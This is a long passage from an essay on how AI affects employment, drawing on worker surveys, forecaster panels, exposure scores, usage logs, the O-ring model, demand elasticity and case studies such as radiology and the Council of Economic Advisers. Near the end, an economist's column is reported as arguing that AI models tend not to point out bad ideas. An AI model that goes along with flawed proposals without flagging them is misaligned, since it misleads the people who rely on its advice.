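A moral objection to AI also protects a job in a different way from a preference for human company. Somebody who thinks a machine should never be a priest may not go to church or contribute to a priest's salary. The objection matters most if it becomes law. Friis and Riley compare it with the taboo on selling organs, which nearly every country bans although some patients would pay for them. A ban on AI therapists would keep human therapists in work even if many clients preferred the software, but without a ban, clients who don't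 object can use it however strongly others disapprove. Imas's argument depends on customers being willing to pay more for a person, which Friis and Riley did not ask about.

### What workers want to hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 and collected the answers in a database called WORKBank. Workers rated how much they would want an AI to do tasks from their own jobs that they do on a computer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before rating each task, they thought about how much they enjoyed it and whether losing it might threaten their job.

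Workers' average rating was above 3 for 46 per cent of the 844 tasks. In 69 per cent of the answers that were at least moderately favourable to automation, workers said it would free their time for more valuable work.

In a spoken interview at the start of the survey, 28 per cent of the workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45 per cent doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23 per cent feared for their jobs, and 16 per cent said it lacked human qualities. This last group, fewer than 5 per cent of all the workers surveyed, talked about losing the "human touch", creative control and the right to make decisions. However, the survey covered computer tasks, so it left out most of what a nurse does at the bedside, where we would expect the human touch to matter most.

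Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where workers welcomed automation for only 17 per cent of tasks. They wanted help with the repetitive parts of the job but not the creative ones. Across all occupations, workers were somewhat less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed. Their enjoyment is a good reason to listen to them, but an illustrator who wants to keep drawing may not find buyers. Most of the designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were proud of their games, but buyers offered more for the AI's games.

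Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they would and wouldn't use AI for. One academic would let it find the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, saying "That wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would use it for infographics but not for pictures of products on sale, because customers have to be able to trust those. They judged each task separately, as in Imas's example of the doctor who gives up the paperwork but keeps the conversation with patients. Their answers also suggest that a survey about whole occupations can make a job look safer than it is. For example, a parent who would never leave a child with a machine may be happy for software to do the nursery's bookings, menus and accounts.

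### Why answers may not last

People gave many of the same answers when the tasks were their own. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf. All had used AI before, and each considered nine of 45 situations, from booking a trip to getting support in emotional distress. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and less willing to delegate mental health, physical health and professional matters. Many wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say.

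People who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling were less willing to delegate it. That preference may not support any jobs, because people who want to keep cooking or writing a journal themselves are not looking to hire someone to do it.

Wheeler and colleagues also found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. Perhaps people who liked the idea of automation were the first to try AI. But if using AI makes people more comfortable with it, today's surveys overstate how much they will resist automation later. Friis and Riley asked respondents to imagine a machine that outperformed people, and probably few of them had much experience with one in the jobs they were rating.

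Survey respondents also don't have to pay for the preferences they state. A parent who calls robot childcare wrong may reconsider if the nursery charges $1,500 a month and the robot $100. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, many people said they would pay less for a story by AI and then paid just as much. Moral objections may be firmer than opinions about stories, because people who think something is wrong often refuse to weigh it against money. Even so, the survey recorded what people expected to feel, and many of them will never have to make the choice.

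### What workers fear and forecasters expect

Workers are much more worried about the next few years than forecasters are. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers, on average, put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent. As the technology spread, job postings and layoffs in the occupations more exposed to it showed no statistically significant change. Workers in Britain and the United States expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves, according to *What is Work For?* (2026).

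Economists surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expected American unemployment to average about 4.4 per cent in June 2027. The most optimistic quarter expected it to fall towards 4 per cent, and the most pessimistic quarter expected about 4.7 per cent. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that total employment will be 1 per cent higher in 2027, 0.5 per cent lower in 2030 and 4 per cent lower in 2035.

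Economists disagree even about whether AI will increase or reduce the number of jobs in the longer term. The Wall Street Journal asked a panel of 16 economists about AI's effects, and Chandar, who was on the panel, reports the answers in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. Everyone who answered expected higher productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected a net gain. Those expecting a loss included Restrepo, Daron Acemoglu and Chandar.

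The question set no date and did not define job loss, so people who forecast "net job loss" could have different dates in mind, and could mean either mass unemployment or early retirement. Chandar was thinking about the share of people of prime working age who will be working or looking for work 50 years from now. He expects this share to fall mainly because AI will make people rich enough to stop working. If the government paid everybody a million dollars a year, fewer people would work, even if jobs were still available.

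### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this confusion by asking for numerical forecasts for fixed dates. Its co-authors include Trammell and Abaluck. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Only about 3 per cent of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers for experience and region.

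Each respondent gave an overall forecast, plus forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The survey closed in February 2026, so the forecasts do not reflect later developments in AI.

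The economists forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 per cent in January 2025. The last column combines each economist's own uncertainty with the disagreement among them, leaving out the lowest and highest tenths.

| Economists' forecast of participation | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2030, overall | 61% | 57% to 65% |
| 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 59% | 53% to 64% |
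| 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | below 45% to 65% |

The economists' median forecast for 2050 suggests a gradual decline in labour force participation, within a range that runs from a collapse to a rate slightly higher than today's. They put about a one-in-seven chance on participation below 45 per cent, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

Some of the fall in participation would happen anyway as the population ages. With slow AI progress, the economists expected participation of 59.2 per cent in 2050, about 4 percentage points higher than with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute this gap to AI and estimate it at about 10 million jobs.

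The other groups' median forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress were close to the economists', at 54 per cent for the AI experts, 54.6 for the superforecasters and 57.7 for the public. Opinions differed much more within each group than between groups. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from how fast they expected AI to improve. Imas and Trammell disagree in the same way. Both accept that machines may do nearly everything, so watching AI improve will not alone settle their argument.

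Economists' forecasts are consistent with Imas's view of where the jobs will be. Care and service occupations make up about 46 per cent of the American labour force. The median economist expected this share to be 52.5 per cent in 2050, or 57.1 per cent if AI progress is rapid. For 2030, economists were most confident of growth in personal care, personal services, health professions and the armed forces, and least confident of growth in jobs for clerks, machine operators and assemblers.

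Customers' preference for dealing with people would not easily explain why the armed forces are on that list. Karger and colleagues describe the growing jobs as ones that involve physical presence, human contact or security and are hard to automate. An ageing population will also need more care, whoever provides it. The economists may therefore agree with Imas about which jobs will grow without sharing his reason.

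AI experts expected a smaller rise in care and service work under rapid progress, to 49.8 per cent of the labour force, while the public expected a fall to 42 per cent. The public were predicting the economy, not their own spending, but Imas's relational sector depends on them as customers.

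## Usage logs and exposure scores: which tasks AI is taking over

To see which work AI is already changing, researchers use exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. AI companies also publish logs of the tasks people use their products for. Neither measures job losses. Imas complains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" picture 80 per cent of it disappearing.

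### How an exposure score works

Exposure scores start from O\*NET, the government's task database. In November, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, scored all 18,796 of its occupation-task pairs. They had seven AI models judge whether a current AI assistant could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the assistant could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. They averaged the seven scores, giving more weight to models whose answers fitted records of how people use Claude. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by how much of the job each task takes up.

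Among lawyers' tasks, preparing briefs and filing appeals scored 1, and presenting cases to judges and juries scored 0. Searching a firm's own archive of old cases is the kind of task that scores 0.5, because the assistant would need special access to the firm's systems. A lawyer who spends 40 per cent of the week on briefs, 30 per cent on the archive and 30 per cent in court would score 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55.

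The 0.5 credit for software that nobody has built yet is a convention. With no credit the lawyer would score 0.40, and with full credit 0.70. Mouchel and colleagues put 30.1 million American workers in occupations that score above 0.5, but that number falls to 8.6 million with no credit and rises to 45 million with full credit. They argue that more evidence about AI cannot settle which figure is right, because the answer depends on what the score is for.

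Many economists still use scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which people and GPT-4 rated how exposed tasks are to AI. These scores are old, and scores of this type can also be unstable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel and colleagues asked a model to rate tasks without giving it any evidence. When they changed the setting that controls how random its answers are, more than a fifth of the ratings changed. When models could consult news reports and research, fewer than 2 per cent changed.

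Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, from March 2026, uses a stricter measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if the 2023 scores rate it as feasible and people use Claude for it at work often enough. It counts in full if they hand it over to Claude and half if they work on it with Claude. If lawyers use Claude only to help draft briefs, and not for the archive or in court, our lawyer's score falls from 0.55 to 0.20.

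### Which occupations score highest and lowest

Computer programmers rank highest on Anthropic's measure, with 75 per cent of their work covered. Customer service representatives follow with 70 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, and data entry keyers with 67 per cent. Thirty per cent of American workers score zero, including cooks, bartenders, dishwashers, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Even in computing and mathematical jobs, where the 2023 scores suggest AI could speed up 94 per cent of tasks, Anthropic found that Claude covered 33 per cent.

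Mouchel and colleagues give high scores to paralegals (0.86) and market research analysts (0.89). The average score is 0.42 for the best-paid fifth of workers and 0.09 for the worst-paid fifth.

Most of the jobs on Imas's list are near the bottom of the exposure rankings. Cooks and bartenders score zero on Anthropic's measure. General paediatricians score 0.05 in the November index, down from 0.48 in the 2023 scores. Teachers fall in between because AI can mark homework but cannot manage a classroom. The OECD compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires, and it also finds the largest gaps in jobs that depend on understanding people, exercising judgement and taking responsibility.

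Mouchel and colleagues instructed the models to give a zero to any task that is mostly physical or depends on dealing with people face to face in a way that text cannot replace. Counselling families, a task of neuropsychologists, and advising patients, a task of chiropractors, therefore score zero. These scores don't take into account whether the families might accept advice from a chatbot, as many users of the therapy chatbot Therabot did. A low score for care work mainly reflects an assumption that it has to happen in person, so it should not be taken as support for the relational sector.

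Anthropic's measure has a different limitation, because it counts only what people do with Claude for work. Nurses' exposure rises when they use Claude to write up notes, but the scores for doctors and therapists don't change when a patient asks Claude about a symptom instead of seeing a doctor, or talks to it instead of a therapist, as Jasmine Sun did. This kind of substitution would hurt relational workers most, and it may be common. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that people's conversations shift at weekends from business letters and slides towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

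A score of zero can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Nearly a quarter of the tasks for which Mouchel and colleagues had clear records of Claude use were in their "no exposure" group. These tasks include preparing and delivering chemistry lectures, and writing up patients' histories in intensive care. People can find AI useful for part of a task without halving the time it takes.

### What people use Claude for

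About 30 per cent of Claude use involves computing and mathematical work, which employs 4 per cent of Americans. Management accounts for 4 per cent of sessions and 7 per cent of jobs, and transport, food preparation and construction hardly appear. People also use AI much more for some tasks than others within the same occupation. Anthropic's study of 207,049 research sessions, published in November, found that a third were for data analysis, which takes up about 28 per cent of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than data analysis did.

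Use has spread since 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), people could use AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 per cent of jobs, up from 36 per cent in early 2025. Some of that rise may come from larger samples, which pick up rarer uses.

Anthropic classes a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and then gives little further input or only sends back corrections. If the user and Claude work on something together, it classes the conversation as augmentation. In February 2025, Anthropic's first report put automation at 43 per cent of conversations. Anthropic found that by September automation made up about half of conversations in the chat app and 77 per cent among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. In November 2025 the chat app's conversations were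 still split about evenly, with slightly more augmentation than automation.

The even split between augmentation and automation in the chat app probably understates how much work people now hand over, because some have moved to products that need less supervision. In the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, a typical conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which can work for hours by itself, the typical user types a single instruction. Anthropic estimates that about two-thirds of Claude Code's extra autonomy comes from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from people using it for different tasks.

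Anthropic also asked about 9,700 users how much of their own work AI could do entirely on its own. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, the experienced workers were more likely to mention building trust and managing people. Workers judging their own jobs may overrate what makes them hard to replace, but they also know parts of the job that no task list includes. Researchers reviewing exposure measures for O\*NET similarly warn that scoring tasks alone may overstate AI's effect because it leaves out how workers adapt and help one another.

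### One company's customers

Claude's users are an unusual group of workers, dominated by programmers. Only 12 per cent of the survey respondents whose use Anthropic could examine were women. A study OpenAI published in September 2025 found that about 4 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. Microsoft researchers who built a similar measure from Copilot conversations ranked interpreters and translators highest, not programmers.

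The bias also affects scores that rely on Claude data. When Mouchel and colleagues gave more weight to models that matched Claude use, the average score fell by about a third for the worst-paid fifth of workers and by 15 per cent for the best-paid fifth. Hotel staff may therefore score low partly because few of them are Claude customers. Their employer might handle bookings and complaints with another company's AI, and Anthropic's logs would not include that use. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the version without Claude data for measuring what AI can do. Another remedy is to combine companies' data. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures, one of which draws on queries to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

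### When some of the tasks go

Even if an exposure score is right that AI will take over a quarter of an occupation's tasks, the effect on pay depends on which tasks those are. Bookkeepers lost their easier tasks and earned more, while warehouse workers lost their harder ones and earned less. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, expect the number of jobs to move in the opposite direction from pay, because more people can do easier work.

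Between 1980 and 2018, bookkeepers' real hourly wages rose by nearly 40 per cent while their employment fell by a third, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on occupations across the American economy. To avoid judging which tasks are difficult, they treated specialised vocabulary in official task descriptions as a sign of expert work. They then compared descriptions from the late 1970s with recent ones to see which tasks had disappeared. Wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed the less expert tasks, while wages fell and employment rose where it had removed the more expert ones.

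This helps to explain how bookkeepers could lose jobs while their pay rose, but the 40 per cent is based on the average pay of whoever held the job in each year. That average would rise if the least qualified bookkeepers left, even if nobody got a raise. The higher pay also did not help someone who lost a bookkeeping job in 1990.

Older software mostly followed fixed rules, so it took over routine work. AI can take on a lawyer's briefs as well as a clerk's data entry, and many occupations could lose hard and easy tasks together. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* presents an economic model in which a job's wage depends on the most expert task it contains. In that model, a nurse's pay could fall towards a care aide's if AI took over the clinical judgement, but not if it took over only the forms.

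### The O-ring model

Autor and Thompson explain who can do the remaining work. Imas draws on *O-Ring Automation* to explain why that work might become more valuable. In that paper, Gans and Goldfarb apply Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one failed step can ruin the whole product, to the tasks within a single job. The quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, and a worker who automates one task can spend more time on the rest.

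A teacher might have six hours a day to split between planning lessons, marking and teaching. In this simplified example, the quality of each task equals the hours the teacher spends on it, and the overall result is the three qualities multiplied together. Two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. If software takes over the marking at the same quality of 2, the teacher can spend three hours on each of the other tasks, and the result is 2 × 3 × 3, or 18. Software that marks less well than the teacher can still improve the result. At a quality of 1 the result is 9, but at 0.5 it is 4.5, and the school would be better off without the software.

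In general, a worker with H hours and n tasks produces more after handing over k of them at machine quality θ if:

θ^k × (H ÷ (n − k))^(n − k) > (H ÷ n)^n

If software also takes over the planning, the teacher spends all six hours teaching. The table shows what happens as the software improves. The third column assumes that software also does the teaching, as well as it does the other tasks, and the fourth shows the difference the teacher makes. The last column assumes instead that parents never value teaching by a machine at more than 2, however good it gets.

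| Quality of the software | Result with the teacher | Result with software alone | What the teacher adds | What the teacher adds if parents rate machine teaching at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 54 | 27 | 27 | 36 |
| 4 | 96 | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 150 | 125 | 25 | 100 |
| 6 | 216 | 216 | 0 | 144 |

The school will not pay a teacher more than the value the teacher adds. In the fourth column, that value doubles as the software improves, then falls to zero once the software can teach as well as the teacher. A reader of Imas's essay anticipated this, warning white-collar workers that they would become more and more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable.

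In the last column, the teacher's value keeps rising. The only difference is that parents want a person to do the teaching and will not accept a machine as equivalent. The O-ring model shows how much this preference would be worth if parents had it, but not whether they do. Cheap, excellent software for everything else makes the human part matter more.

Something like the table's early rows is already happening at Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Staff attention now limits how much the agents can usefully do.

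### When the O-ring argument fails

The model shows how much one worker adds but not how many workers the employer needs. In the example, a teacher with software for planning and marking produces three times as much as before. If the school wants the same total output, it needs only a third as many teachers. Imas makes the same point with a calculator factory whose workers become ten times as productive. If people don't buy more calculators at the lower price, nine in ten workers lose their jobs. Finding out how often firms respond this way requires studies of the firms themselves.

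The argument also depends on extra time always improving the remaining task. But a class may gain nothing from more than three hours with the same teacher. In that case, the teacher could take a second class, and the school could manage with half the staff.

In the model, jobs made of one or two main tasks benefit little from automation, because workers have nothing left to concentrate on once those tasks are automated. Imas's example is long-haul driving, where drivers spend most of their time on one task. He also thinks firms will work hardest to automate such jobs. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If it is the last task that needs a person, the firm saves the whole wage, but if 19 others remain, it still has to employ someone. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose exposure scores are modest, than about management consultants, whose scores are high but who also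 advise clients and run teams.

Finally, doing one task well does not always raise the value of the others. If a school can buy marking from one company and lesson plans from another without affecting what happens in class, it can replace each part of the job separately, and the teacher gains much less from good software.

### What the human part has to earn

Imas's relational workers are people whose other tasks AI has taken over, so their jobs depend on what the human part is worth by itself. Nobody can observe that value for doctors today, because patients buy the diagnosis and the conversation together.

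Suppose a doctor costs a clinic $120 an hour and sees a patient for 20 minutes, 12 of them spent on records and diagnosis. The visit costs $40. If software takes over those 12 minutes at almost no cost, the remaining conversation costs $16. The job survives as relational work only if patients or their insurers will pay $16 more to spend eight minutes with a person than to hear the same thing from the software. Even then, a clinic with the same number of patients needs only 40 per cent of the doctors' hours. Doctors would keep all their hours only if patients wanted 20 minutes of conversation and thought it worth $40.

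The clinic could also hire a friendly assistant at $30 an hour, who could hold the eight-minute conversation for $4. The doctor keeps the work only if patients value a doctor's company at least $12 more than the assistant's, and they may not once the software is making the diagnosis.

However, the human part of a job may be harder to separate from the rest. *Workflows and Automation* describes a model in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. A doctor who has stopped reading test results may be less able to answer a frightened patient's questions, and a teacher who no longer marks homework may take longer to notice which child is struggling. Such workers might keep doing tasks that software could do because this makes them better at the part customers value, and the assistant paid $30 an hour would then be a poor substitute for them.

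Where the human step falls in a process may also matter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring ones in a single run. Interrupting the run for a person takes time, so a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better. A clinic may therefore be quicker to hand software the opening questions about symptoms than the explanation of the diagnosis, even if patients would rather answer those questions with a nurse. The explanation comes at the end, where using a person interrupts the run least.

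Classroom teachers are in a stronger position than doctors, because many pupils share the cost of one teacher. A teacher who costs a school $60 an hour and has a class of 25 costs $2.40 per pupil per hour. Even if software supplied all the explanations and marking, most parents would probably still pay that much for an adult who keeps order, knows the children and gets them to work. But many more people could do this job than could teach chemistry, so on Autor and Thompson's evidence its pay would fall towards that of childcare workers.

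## Inside firms: does more output per worker mean fewer workers?

If AI halves the time a piece of work takes, a firm can do the same amount with half its staff or twice as much with all of them. The choice depends mostly on how much sales rise when the price falls, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1.5 means a 1 per cent cut in price raises sales by about 1.5 per cent. Demand is elastic when this figure is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

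Suppose an agency employs 100 developers, who build 1,000 websites a year that sell for $20,000 each. AI halves the labour in each website, and the agency halves its price. A thousand websites now need only 50 developers, so the agency must sell 2,000 to keep all 100 busy. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, it sells about 2,830 and must hire 41 more developers. If the elasticity is 0.5, it sells about 1,410 and needs only 71 developers.

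| Price elasticity | New price | Websites sold | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $10,000 | 2,830 | 141 |
| 1 | $10,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | 1,410 | 71 |
| 1.5 | $15,000 | 1,540 | 77 |

In the last row, the agency loses 23 developers even though demand is elastic, because wages make up only half the cost of a website. AI does not reduce the other half, which covers expenses such as rent and advertising, so the agency can cut its price by only a quarter. It would need an elasticity of about 2.4 to keep all 100 developers. A firm that takes the savings as profit and keeps its price the same gets no extra sales from them.

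A firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, so its headcount is a poor guide to employment across the occupation. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* reports that companies using AI intensively increased their workforce by 10 per cent. Some of those companies were probably already growing and had more money to spend on AI, and others may have grown at the expense of competitors that cut staff.

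### Software

Software tools record nearly everything developers do, so researchers know more about AI's effect on software development than on any other work. Early trials, mostly of tools that suggested the next lines of code, found that developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers working on their own projects were 19 per cent slower with AI. Later studies cover much stronger tools and follow developers for longer.

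*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output by pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues check before accepting. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The typical change had also become larger, and developers did not undo a greater share of them.

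To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. They estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once. Better models may explain some of it, but the data cannot show how much.

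The company did not need fewer developers when output per developer doubled. Its total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some may have been managers returning to programming, since managers gained most from AI. The company also sells AI products and may have been growing anyway, so we can't attribute the extra contributors to elastic demand.

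Each reviewer's load doubled, and the company responded mainly by handing reviews to software. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. In the O-ring model, the step that still needs a person becomes more valuable as the others improve, but this company found human review too slow and cut back on it.

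Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved bundles of changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases (finished versions people can install).

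These measures have very different implications for jobs. For every 100 developers it had, a firm would need about 36 to produce as many commits as before, but about 77 to produce as many releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages, where people still review changes and decide what to publish. AI may speed up those stages too, as it did with reviewing at the company studied by He and colleagues, which would bring the second figure closer to the first.

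The growth in new software has not yet led to more use. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on Apple's and Google's app stores and among extensions for the Chrome browser. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. This may be because the apps are poor or because people need time to discover them.

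This is some evidence that demand for software is not elastic, but it is weak evidence about most developers' jobs. Many apps were already free, so AI could not make them cheaper, and people have limited time to spend on their phones. Demirer and colleagues' data leave out software that businesses buy or build for themselves, where I expect demand to respond more to price. A hospital that could never afford its own scheduling system, for example, might order one at half the price.

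Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer recommends companies start by making teams smaller. They could then retrain some developers for the later stages, hire new people for them, or keep everyone and take on more projects. The last option is open only to companies with more projects worth doing.

### Customer support, translation and writing

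In an early study of AI in a workplace, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents in 2020 and 2021, when their employer gave them software that suggested replies. With the software, the agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best gained little.

Agents still typed every reply in that study. Since then, companies have let AI handle whole conversations, and the effect on staffing varies. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000, though it moved some of the affected workers to other jobs. The research firm Gartner surveyed 321 heads of customer service a month later, and only about one in five had reduced staff because of AI. More than half said they had kept the same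 number of agents while serving more customers.

We expect demand for support to be fairly inelastic, because people don't lose their passwords more often when help becomes cheaper. They may ask for help more often if they don't have to wait, which could explain Gartner's result. But the extra requests save agents' jobs only if human agents handle some of those requests.

People translate far more text than they did before free translation software, so demand has been highly elastic, but human translators don't work on most of the extra text. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions that used Google Translate more and less, and estimated in 2025 that machine translation had prevented the creation of about 28,000 translators' jobs between 2010 and 2023. In the website example, developers kept their jobs because each extra website still took some of their time.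 If websites took none of their time, the agency could sell any number without employing developers.

Freelance writers lost work within months of ChatGPT's launch. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that, after the launch, freelancers in the most affected occupations on the platform Upwork won about 2 per cent fewer jobs per month and earned about 5 per cent less. Ole Teutloff and colleagues later estimated that demand for freelance work that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, had fallen 20 to 50 per cent below its expected level. Demand fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks, perhaps because a client can hand a short, self-contained assignment to a chatbot more easily than a long project.

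In more recent research cited by Demirer and colleagues, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that AI had tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of a stock-image marketplace, where AI images greatly expanded the supply and crowded out existing sellers. Output grew in both markets, but established makers did not share in the growth, because newcomers could supply it with AI.

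### Radiologists

Radiologists are the standard example of an occupation that was predicted to disappear but has not. About 37,500 practised in the United States in 2023, according to the Neiman Health Policy Institute, which is affiliated with the American College of Radiology. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 in 2025, 55 per cent more than when Hinton made his prediction. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year.

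Mousa put radiologists' average income at about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 per cent over the same decade, so the real increase was less than a tenth. Chicago Booth Review notes that the profession's college calls the shortage a "crisis", but pay has risen less than one would expect in a crisis. Medicare and private insurers set most of the fees, which may have limited the increase.

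AI has so far made radiologists somewhat faster. In a 2025 study at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in Chicago, they completed X-ray reports 15.5 per cent more efficiently when AI wrote the first draft. Reading images is also only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which it took up 36 per cent of radiologists' time. If AI halved that time, each radiologist would save 18 per cent of the working week, and a 22 per cent increase in scans would fill it again.

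Increases of that size have happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read scans much faster, and according to Mousa the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Insured patients hardly noticed any change in price, but doctors who could get a result within the hour had more reason to order a scan, so the time saved may have raised demand as a price cut would.

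Part of radiology's growth comes from an ageing population, which needs more scans at any price, and hospitals would have been short of radiologists even without the new software. The growth therefore does not show that AI increased the demand for radiologists.

### The ten-person Council

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama. The Council has about 35 staff, who analyse data and write memos for the president. In October 2026 Furman said he would choose today's AI over 20 of them. On November 1, in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman 2026), he wrote that he might have understated his case, because about ten people with AI could do most of what the Council did when he ran it.

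He began with his own career as a junior economist at the Council under Bill Clinton, where he tracked data, drafted reports and helped with speeches. He thinks AI could do 95 per cent of that work with guidance from senior people. The other 5 per cent included finding a new tie for his boss, Joseph Stiglitz, who had spilled something on his. The chair's job is mostly to brief the president, testify to Congress and attend meetings, and he does not think AI can do those things.

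Furman doesn't attribute the chair's safety to seniority. The National Economic Council, also in the White House, hires similar young people, but they spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. He thinks most of them are safer than some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers. An exposure score for "economists" would not capture this difference.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council under Joe Biden, objected that it tailors its work to the president's needs. In *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin 2026), he says that a president wants to know how a jobs report fits the administration's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa. Bernstein doubts that AI will ever be good at reading a room. Furman could accept most of this, because his ten people would handle that part of the work.

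Claudia Sahm, who worked for Furman at the Council, made a stronger objection in a Bloomberg column. She argued that the Council exists to stop bad ideas, and that AI models tend not to point them out. *用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises the column and its example of Kenneth Arrow. Arrow, who later won a Nobel, worked for the Council in the 1960s and wrote a memo there against using atomic bombs to widen the Panama Canal. He considered the memo the most valuable thing he ever did. Sahm thinks staff economists on loan from universities object more often than the chair because they have less to lose.

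That is a good reason to keep some independent people, but we can't infer from it how many are needed. Ten might be enough if the chair chose them for their willingness to disagree. Furman's plan would remove most of the junior staff, who, Sahm also said, are often the first to notice that something is wrong because they have not yet absorbed all of the profession's beliefs.

Casey Mulligan, who served at the Council under Donald Trump, questioned whether the amount of work would stay the same. He built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices needed more economists afterwards, because faster research led people to ask for more of it. Irwin calls this the Jevons paradox, in which a labour-saving tool increases the demand for labour. In the terms of the website example, demand for the offices' research was elastic.

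Furman's estimate assumes inelastic demand for the Council's work. If ten people can do the work of 35, the Council would need three and a half times as much useful work to keep all 35. Federal agencies may well have enough unanswered questions to supply it, but a president cannot read three and a half times as many memos. Furman distinguishes between reproducing the Council's past work and deciding what it should do in future, and he treats the second as more important.

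### Who trains the juniors

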